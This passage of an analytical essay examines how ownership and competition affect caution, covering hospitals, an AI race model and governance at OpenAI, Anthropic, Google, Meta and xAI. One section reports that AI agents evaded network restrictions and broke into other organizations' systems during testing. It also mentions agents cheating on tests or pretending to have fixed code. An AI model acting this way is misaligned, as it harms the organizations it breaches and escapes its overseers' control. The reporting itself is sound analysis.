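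So competition can't be the only thing that keeps nonprofits from doing more. When it eased, they had more room to pursue a mission but did not use it for charity. They may have used it for something the study didn't measure, such as research or training doctors, or the managers may have used it to benefit themselves. The result covers only one state and one kind of mission, but it is a reason not to assume that shielding a nonprofit from competition will make it more charitable.

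### How competition changes an organization

Competition affects mission-driven organizations most directly by taking their customers. Suppose a nonprofit hospital makes $10 million a year from heart surgery and loses $9 million on psychiatric emergencies. A for-profit hospital opens nearby, offers only heart surgery, and takes 40% of the nonprofit's surgery patients. The nonprofit now makes $6 million on surgery and is $3 million short. It has to cut psychiatric care or find another source of income, even though its motives haven't changed. Horwitz and Nichols think this kind of pressure best explains their results. Having for-profit neighbours changed which services nonprofits offered but had no significant effect on their profit margins, as one would expect of organizations that spend whatever they earn.

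Competitors can also leave a nonprofit with the expensive customers. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) studied 509 American hospitals that became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. Hospitals often convert after years of financial trouble. To separate the effects of that trouble from those of conversion, the researchers used changes in state laws that made converting harder or easier. Converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms and treated fewer Medicaid patients. Nearby nonprofits then received more emergency visits and had higher costs.

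In other industries customers can demand the risk themselves, as WesCorp's members did when they compared interest rates.

Capital seems to affect whether an organization stays nonprofit more than it affects everyday behaviour. Horwitz tested whether the cost of raising money explained why hospitals offer different services and concluded that differences in their goals explained it better. Herpfer and colleagues describe converting to for-profit status as usually a last resort for nonprofits that can no longer pay for essential investments. A nonprofit that runs out of capital may therefore keep its principles until it converts.

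There is less evidence about staff. Horwitz cites a study showing that for-profit hospitals pay their top employees substantially more than nonprofits do. The higher pay could draw talented people away from nonprofits, or it could leave nonprofits with people who care more about the work than the money. Both probably happen at some hospitals.

Imitation doesn't require financial pressure. Managers copy a new billing method after seeing a neighbour earn more from it, or a board recruits members with experience of for-profit hospitals. Duggan's results suggest imitation, since a shortage of money did not explain them.

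Finally, competition can make an industry riskier even if no organization in it changes its behavior, because riskier organizations can grow faster. If American stock and mutual thrifts had each started with half of the industry's assets and grown at their average rates before the housing bust, stock thrifts, the riskier group, would have held 55% after three years. Failures may later reverse such a shift, but only after the losses have occurred, which is too late if they are catastrophic.

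Competition can also change who manages an organization. *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) studied a loophole that let hospitals raise their profit margins by five or more percentage points through upcoding. Hospitals that had left more of this money unclaimed were more likely to replace their managers with a for-profit team, so unclaimed profit seems to attract new management.

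This process was slow among hospitals. Horwitz and Nichols report that nonprofits made up 64% of urban general hospitals in 1988 and 65% in 2005, while for-profits rose from 18% to 19%. In a young industry that doubles every year or two, the faster-growing form could take over much sooner. Rapid growth also doesn't prove that a product is better. *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* argues, from a comparison of several countries, that for-profit hospitals owe their growth to government payments rather than greater efficiency.

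### A model of a technology race

Hospitals compete year after year, and losing a small share of patients to competitors rarely forces one to close. A race to develop a new technology may have a single winner, so competitors give up more by being cautious. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI.

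Each of *n* teams building AI has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Without one, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival. If *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

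Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all teams choose the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it. But the team also loses that amount of safety in the *1/n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

*s = μ / (ne)*

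or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
| Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |
| Losing is a fifth as bad (*e* = 0.2) | 0% | 0% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger *μ* makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the danger. For two teams with *e* = 1, it raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, mainly because teams cut safety the most when they know they are closely matched.

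The model doesn't include owners, but ownership would affect it through *e*. Shareholders of the losing company miss out on the profits, so they should mind losing a great deal. Directors who can't keep any profit have one less reason to mind. But a mission can also raise *e*. People who believe that only their own team can be trusted with a dangerous technology may mind losing more than any investor would.

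It also matters whose *e* falls, because the follower's *e* limits how much safety the leader can choose. Suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a little less than *s* − 0.1. The follower gets about *s* − 0.1 if it overtakes and *(1 − e)s* if it doesn't, so it overtakes whenever *es* is greater than 0.1. The leader therefore can't choose safety above 0.1/*e* without losing the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same *e*, but if *e* differs between teams, a leader that gives up its claim on profit becomes no safer in this model unless its rival also minds losing less.

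The model's assumptions are extreme: only one team can win, the teams cannot make agreements, and every precaution slows a team down. The model may be too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that a disaster ruins the teams along with everyone else, which gives them a strong reason to avoid it, whereas most of the harm from an industrial accident falls on outsiders.

### "A rival will do it anyway"

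In the earlier launch example, waiting was better for society because launching offered a gain of $20 million but carried a 1% chance of an accident, with an expected harm to outsiders of $100 million. If a rival might launch a similar product, the decision may change, depending on where the risk comes from.

The first launch by anyone might create all of the risk, for example if it makes public a dangerous discovery that everyone can then copy. If the rival will launch anyway with probability *q*, holding back prevents only *(1 − q)* × 100 of expected harm, which is more than the gain of 20 only if *q* is below 80%.

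Alternatively, each launch might add its own 1% risk, as each chemical plant adds to the danger for its own neighbours. Holding back then prevents the full 100 whatever the rival does, so the argument that a rival will launch anyway fails. Most of the harms in the evidence on hospitals and power plants are of this kind. If a patient dies because one hospital cut its nurses, that hospital could have prevented the death by keeping them, even if other hospitals were cutting theirs.

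Many risks come partly from whoever launches first and partly from each company's own product. If *f* is the fraction that comes from whoever launches first, holding back prevents 100 × *(1 − fq)*, and the company should launch only if *f* times *q* is more than 80%. Even if the rival is certain to launch (*q* = 1), *f* has to be above 80%. People who use the argument usually defend their estimate of *q* and say little about *f*.

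Few controllers count harm to strangers in full, so the next table shows the minimum weight that shareholders, or the manager from the earlier example whose funding is at risk, would have to give each dollar strangers lose before they would choose to wait. It assumes that the first launch creates all the risk.

| Chance that the rival launches anyway | Expected harm prevented by waiting, in millions | Shareholders | Manager with no share in the gain |
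|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 19 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 50% | $50 | 38 cents | 0.9 cents |
| 80% | $20 | 96 cents | 2.3 cents |
| 95% | $5 | $3.84 | 9 cents |

Competition weakens shareholders' and the manager's reasons to wait in the same proportion, but the manager has far less to give up by waiting. If a rival is 95% likely to launch, shareholders would have to care more about strangers' money than their own to wait, while the manager would need only modest concern for it. This assumes waiting still carries a 10% chance of losing the organization's funding, but that chance probably rises when a rival is so likely to launch. If it rises to 50%, the manager's last figure becomes 49 cents, and removing equity loses much of its advantage.

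The value of *q* also depends on what the company does. Suppose two companies each have controllers who count the harm in full, and the first launch creates all the risk. If each expects the other to wait, both do best by waiting, since launching would gain 20 and cause harm of 100. If each expects the other to launch, both launch. They could avoid this by agreeing to wait, and neither would want to break the agreement as long as it could see the other keeping it. Two companies whose shareholders ignore the harm would launch whatever they expected and would have no reason to want an agreement. Giving controllers no claim on profit may therefore help more when all the main competitors do it.

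A more ambitious version of the argument, which leaders of AI companies have used to explain their pace, holds that a careful developer should launch first to keep a careless one from doing so. Suppose the company's product carries a 0.5% risk, the rival's carries 1%, and whoever launches first creates all the risk. Launching causes an expected harm of 50, and waiting causes an expected harm of *q* × 100, where *q* is the probability that the rival launches. If *q* is more than 50%, the company reduces expected harm by going first, even before counting its own gain.

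The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the strong assumption that the rival's later launch adds no risk. If the rival's product adds its own risk, the company has simply added 50 to the total. The argument also assumes that the company will remain the more careful developer while hurrying to be first, and the race model suggests that hurrying makes teams less careful. Every developer can believe that it is the responsible one, and if two of them do, each will see the other's haste as a reason to hurry.

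### When a difference should survive competition

A manager who has secure funding and no share in the gain has no reason to launch, even if a rival certainly will. An endowment or a long-term grant should therefore protect a mission better than legal form alone, although the Californian hospitals show that organizations with spare money don't always use it well.

Customers can also preserve a difference between nonprofits and for-profits if they want it. Grant, Kesternich and Van Biesebroeck (2019), in *Entry decisions and asymmetric competition between non-profit and for-profit homes*, found that German nonprofit and for-profit care homes compete with each other, but much more with homes of their own type. Families seem to see the two types as different services, so a nonprofit home can spend more on care without losing all its customers to a cheaper competitor. Customer demand like this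 protects the customers themselves more than it protects outsiders.

The law can make it financially costly to abandon the mission. Herpfer and colleagues point out that when hospitals converted to for-profit status, they cut services they had needed to provide to keep their tax exemption. Converted hospitals earned more from surgery but were no more profitable overall, because they now paid tax and received less public support. Herpfer and colleagues conclude that the public gets roughly as much community value from nonprofit hospitals as it pays for. Capps and colleagues are more doubtful, since they found that nonprofits provided only slightly more unpaid care than for-profits of similar size. If Herpfer and colleagues are right, the difference between nonprofits and for-profits lasts partly because the public keeps paying for it. Such payments would protect outsiders only if organizations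 had to avoid the harm in question to receive them.

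## Who owns the leading AI developers, and who can stop a release?

In theory, a nonprofit or trust that controls an AI developer could hold back a dangerous product that shareholders would launch. For that to work, the people in control should not share in the gains, and the developer's funding should not depend on launching. Of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic have given formal power to people with a public mission. At Google, Meta and xAI, founders hold much of the voting power and a lot of stock. All five have shareholders who expect a profit.

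### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research lab in 2015 and added a capped-profit company in 2019. In late 2024 it announced plans to overhaul this structure. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes reports that the plan would take control away from the nonprofit and lift the caps on investors' returns. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers and experts in law and finance, including at least three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan.

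The October 2025 compromise removed the caps on investors' returns but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the new public benefit corporation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the foundation owns 26% of the company, and a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general preserves its power to appoint and remove every director. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff own most of the rest. Carlsberg's foundation also controls the brewer with a similar share of the capital.

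The foundation therefore has a claim on profit, although its board members can't keep any of the money. If OpenAI's value rises by $100 billion, the foundation becomes $26 billion richer and can spend more on its causes. So a director who cares only about the mission may still want the company to grow quickly.

At OpenAI, management normally decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. But under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security matters.

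The weak point is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. Fried and Reiter found that the foundation had put all but one of its own directors on the company's board. A director who votes to halt a release may therefore be halting a plan they approved in their other role. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." There are two partial safeguards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

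### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. A trust with no claim on the profits guards its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created a special class of stock for the trust, which gave it more power to elect directors as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. The prospectus for the share sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock. The table combines the prospectus with details from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

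| Class | Main holders | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the seven co-founders | Yes | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | The co-founders together | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
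| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders elect the other three directors in general votes, so public shareholders can't elect anyone the founders oppose. Public votes matter mostly when the founders can't agree, because the founders' votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

The founders still have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, roughly 1.4% of the company, which would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each of them about $4 billion and would not reduce their control. The pledge shrinks a founder's personal gain from a risky launch, but in the earlier worked example, even a small personal gain was enough to make a manager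 launch.

The founders' share disappears once the entity that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. When the founders' share disappears, directors will start serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore expects the founders to run the company for a long time and the trust to run it after them.

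The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped select the first ones. In late October the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that its last holder, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee with no financial interest in a company can later acquire one by joining it, though there is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. This risk is less of a concern with the older directors of Danish foundations.

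The trust has also not always had its majority on the board in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), lists the directors as of October 7. The trust had filled only three of its four seats, because it had not replaced a director who resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and a representative of the investors. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so if the trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei would normally have decided.

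It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to explicitly require deferring to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to loops, Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Its surest way to do so would be to persuade or replace the directors it elected, and the board would then have to instruct management. That would probably take longer than a veto by OpenAI's committee, and a company can release a finished model in a day.

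Other people can also overrule the trustees. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove its directors. The charter contained no such rule, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together.

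The employees' voting stock pays nothing, and employees lose it if they go to work for a rival. But AI companies pay much of their staff partly in ordinary shares, so many of the people who could overrule the trustees would gain from the company's growth. Staff may still side with the trustees, since some joined because of the mission.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three developers have no foundation or trust above them, but their ordinary shareholders have little control. Like Anthropic, these companies have shares with unequal votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that such structures are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. They are now common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

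Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to the trading platform Webull. Elon Musk has similar control at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long had about half of the votes. Google's prospectus for its 2004 public offering included its motto, "Don't Be Evil," but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the words were not legally binding.

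A founder with a majority of the votes can be cautious because the other shareholders can't replace the board when a delay hurts profits. Mark Zuckerberg could therefore cancel a release at Meta and keep his job, but nobody else at the company could make him cancel one. Founders like him also gain more than almost anyone else when the share price rises.

| Developer | Who gets the profit | Who elects the board | Who decides on a release | Who can remove the guardians |
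|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors, staff and the foundation (26%) | The foundation | The chief executive, but the foundation's safety committee can halt it | No investor; the foundation is independent of them |
| Anthropic | Investors, founders, staff and a public benefit fund | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Management, with no explicit rule that the board must approve | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
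| Google | Alphabet's shareholders | Shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | Management | There are none |
| Meta | Shareholders | Zuckerberg | Management, under Zuckerberg | There are none |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Shareholders, with Musk holding extra votes | Management, under Musk | There are none |

None of the five developers has removed owners' equity. Shareholders hold the residual claim at each one, and limited liability protects them. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some control rights to people who can't profit personally. Anthropic's trustees come closest to control without equity because their trust has no claim on profit either, but they share power with founders who own billions of dollars of stock. OpenAI's foundation doesn't have to share power in this way, but it owns a quarter of the company.

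### Formal power and real leverage

Weiss doubts that structures like these do much to protect the public, mainly because an AI developer depends on people who can withdraw their money, computing power or expertise. They can put pressure on the directors without having a vote. OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days because staff and investors revolted. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in to keep the company from failing.

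Anthropic's contracts show what this leverage can look like. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, but if the trust delayed a major model for a year and revenue missed the targets, Anthropic might not receive some of Google's money. In the earlier worked example, a manager with nothing to gain from launching launched anyway once waiting put the funding at risk.

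Anthropic could survive a delayed release that would ruin a smaller developer. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. But it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash, and it will need revenue from new models to pay for that.

The guardians may also know too little. An engineer who built a model usually understands its dangers better than an outside director, so Weiss argues that a director without a conflict of interest may still make worse decisions about safety. Anthropic's trust is open to this criticism, and Mowshowitz says it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. OpenAI's foundation has two specialists, Kolter and Christiano. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Spanish savings banks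 with better-qualified chairmen had fewer bad loans, but the experts at WesCorp made errors as bad as anyone's.

### Does capping profits make investors more careful?

Weiss argues that the profit caps OpenAI used until 2025 can make investors less willing to pay for safety, although limiting their gains seems likely to do the opposite. Safety work often costs money now and pays off later, if at all, and a cap takes away much of the reason to wait for the payoff.

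Suppose a developer's investors can receive at most $100 billion. If the developer releases its model now, it will be worth exactly $100 billion. If it spends another year on safety, two outcomes are equally likely: customers trust it more and it is worth $300 billion, or a rival takes the market and it is worth $40 billion. The developer would be worth $170 billion on average after the delay, so investors without a cap would choose to wait. Investors with the cap would receive either $100 billion or $40 billion after the delay, an average of $70 billion, so they would prefer the $100 billion from releasing now.

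Investors' preferences reverse if early release is the gamble. Suppose that releasing now leads to either $300 billion or, after an accident, $40 billion, and that waiting leads to a certain $100 billion. Investors with the cap would prefer to wait, and those without it would prefer to release. A cap discourages any financial gamble, whether careful or reckless. This is the risk-shifting argument from earlier, and it supports Weiss only where caution is the uncertain option. That may often be true in a race, when a delayed developer can't be sure of catching up.

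Caps also have no effect on investors who want something other than a return on their shares. A cloud company that buys a stake in an AI developer may mainly want early access to the technology or a customer for its data centres. After its return on the shares reaches the cap, it still earns money on the computing power the developer buys. The cap for OpenAI's first investors was so high that it probably influenced few decisions.

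### What a public benefit charter adds

Supporters of the public benefit corporation say it frees directors to put the public first without fear of shareholder lawsuits. Weiss thinks this fear is mostly unfounded. Directors of an ordinary company can already defend safety spending as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Startup investors also seldom sue, because suing would damage their reputations.

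The sale of a company is the best counterexample. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum, because the price was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price, and the Delaware ruling of July 2026 supports that view. This could matter a great deal if a careless company offered to buy an AI developer.

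Directors' permission to protect the public is of little use if the people who elect them don't want them to use it. Anthropic set up its trust to address this problem. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as an addition to the public benefit form, which by itself leaves shareholders to elect the directors. The trust controls four seats, so most directors no longer depend on investors for their jobs. Weiss's criticism of the legal form doesn't apply to this part of the design, although the points about money and expertise do.

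Weiss also worries that unusual structures will scare off investors and talented staff, which would harm the public if it slowed useful products. That has not happened to Anthropic, which raised its $141 billion with the trust already in place. A developer with less eager investors might have to drop such a structure to raise money at all.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics expect mission guardians to be too timid, because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff and gain nothing by resisting. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much, because nobody can hold them to account and they lose no money if they damage the company. Fried and Reiter's main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

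When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states sold their holdings in Unilever, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

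Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who had apparently acted partly out of concern for safety lost their seats and, later, several safety-minded researchers left to start competitors. This example is less certain, because an independent review attributed the board's action to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's restructuring did little to reduce the danger, since investors still can't remove the foundation. They prefer Anthropic's design because trustees who know that investors can dismiss them will hesitate to provoke a crisis.

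Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, including an ice cream maker. Danish foundations also outvote investors, but their charters rarely give them a reason to sacrifice the company.

A kill switch can also put people outside the company at risk. In the earlier launch example, shareholders gained from a launch whose expected harm to outsiders was far larger than that gain. Trustees who blocked the launch would be doing their job, and shareholders would have a good reason to dismiss them. The switch protects investors from foolish trustees, but it also weakens trustees when the safe choice would cost shareholders the most. Whether it is a good idea depends on which situation is more common, and three companies are too few to tell.

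The same trade-off helps explain why some experts defend the OpenAI settlement despite its flaws. Aprill thinks it protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit making charitable grants, with little say over the business. Frazier is interested in Anthropic's trust for similar reasons but calls choosing five people for such a task "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

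The protections could also change. An observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. According to Stokel-Walker, changing Anthropic's structure would require substantial agreement among several parties. The founders would be the hardest to bypass because they hold 50.1% of the general votes.

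## Have AI developers with a mission in control been more cautious?

A nonprofit board has used its full power over a leading AI developer only once. On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

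The directors lost because OpenAI's staff could leave. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, Microsoft quickly hired Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, and many of the top researchers would have followed them. The directors would then have controlled a company with few people left to do its work. Employees also had money at stake, since they held a capped claim on OpenAI's profits, but that is probably not the whole explanation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that even engineers who worry about AI want to work where the most advanced systems are.

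The chief executive's dismissal in 2023 is a poor test of whether such a board would hold back a dangerous product. An independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the staff never had to weigh their jobs against a specific danger to the public. The directors had also taken the most disruptive step available to them, because removing a popular chief executive threatened the whole company. Delaying one model for three months might have cost some revenue without provoking a revolt. A board that intervenes in smaller ways might keep its authority, but directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to intervene at all.

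Afterwards the balance of power moved away from the nonprofit. Microsoft obtained a nonvoting board seat, which it later gave up. By late 2024, many insiders thought OpenAI was neglecting its safety commitments in order to release products faster. The October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general gave the foundation clearer rights over releases.

### How outsiders rate the companies

One dismissal reveals little about everyday caution, so researchers have tried to grade it. Many developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they will detect dangerous abilities in their models and respond to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%,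 with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

These scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Most of the frameworks also leave the important decisions open. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" applied to steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who would decide.

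The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing, past harms and protection for whistleblowers. The table gives the results for the five leading American developers, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

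| Developer | Who guards the mission | Overall score | Governance | Plans for extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | A foundation that elects the whole board | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Nobody | 2.01 | C− | D |
| Meta | Nobody | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| xAI | Nobody | 0.65 | F | F |

The two developers with mission guardians took the top two places. If grades were unrelated to ownership, this would happen by chance once in 36 times among nine companies, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the governance grade depends partly on a company's legal structure, so mission control raises a company's score directly, as well as through any caution it produces. Without the governance grade, the order stays the same but OpenAI is only slightly ahead of Google. The other five grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic,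 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google.

The ordinary stock companies differ more from one another than the best of them differs from Anthropic. Google scored 1.4 points above xAI and 0.7 below Anthropic. Google isn't controlled by a foundation or a trust, so something else must make it more careful than xAI. In an interview for *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, wondered whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and most experienced, but declined to guess.

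The index also relies mainly on public information. The institute concedes that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, the area where Anthropic scores best, but a company can publish a great deal and still take large risks.

xAI is the only one of the five to have given up a public-benefit form completely. The Future of Life Institute reports that it registered as an ordinary company in Nevada in March 2023, became a benefit corporation a month later and quietly dropped that status in May 2024. Its rank in the index fell from fourth to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, too long after the change to blame it. The episode mostly shows how easily a founder with control can discard a promise that no guardian protects.

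### What the models did

Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems without permission. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar during testing, and The Indian Express reported the same of Google's Gemini in September.

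Companies with and without mission guardians all had such incidents, but counting them would not show which companies were more careful. Anthropic found its cases because it searched for them. A company that never searched its records would look safer because it would have nothing to report.

Standardized tests avoid that problem, but they measure models' behavior rather than developers' caution. If testers gave every company's AI agents the same tasks, and one company's best model cheated in 8% of runs and its cheapest in 60%, the two would differ by 52 percentage points despite having the same owners.

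A model's behavior is weak evidence of its developer's caution. Customers will eventually notice if an agent only pretends to have fixed their program, so shareholders have their own reasons to want honest models. In such cases, the theory of hidden quality predicts little difference between forms of ownership. A company's caution matters more in decisions customers never see, such as whether to run a risky test on a system connected to the internet, or whether to train a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it.

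### The promise to pause

Promises to stop are closer to those decisions. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards such a model would need. Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The purpose was to make that decision calmly in advance, because it would be hard to make in the middle of a race.

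But a promise to pause puts a developer at a disadvantage if rivals don't make the same promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) traces how Anthropic's wording changed, and Fortune (2025) quotes the corresponding clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Date | Developer | If its safeguards aren't ready | If rivals carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It will pause | It may loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
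| October 2024 | Anthropic | It will pause | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It will pause development of a model at the "Critical" level | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It no longer promises to pause | It keeps its existing safeguards, and adds stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

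Anthropic first promised to pause with almost no exceptions, then dropped the promise for two main reasons. It argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that commitments made alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission could trigger the pause.

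The argument about rivals is a version of the earlier argument that a careful developer should go first. It is weak for accidents that a company's own models cause, such as the break-ins of 2026, and stronger for the risk that somebody builds a system that no one can control.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came partly round to it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company be honest about what it won't do than maintain a promise it would break. But they think a pause would have shown the public and regulators that a leading developer considered the danger serious. They don't expect the same effect from a published report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead. They also argue that if acting alone would hurt any company too much, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

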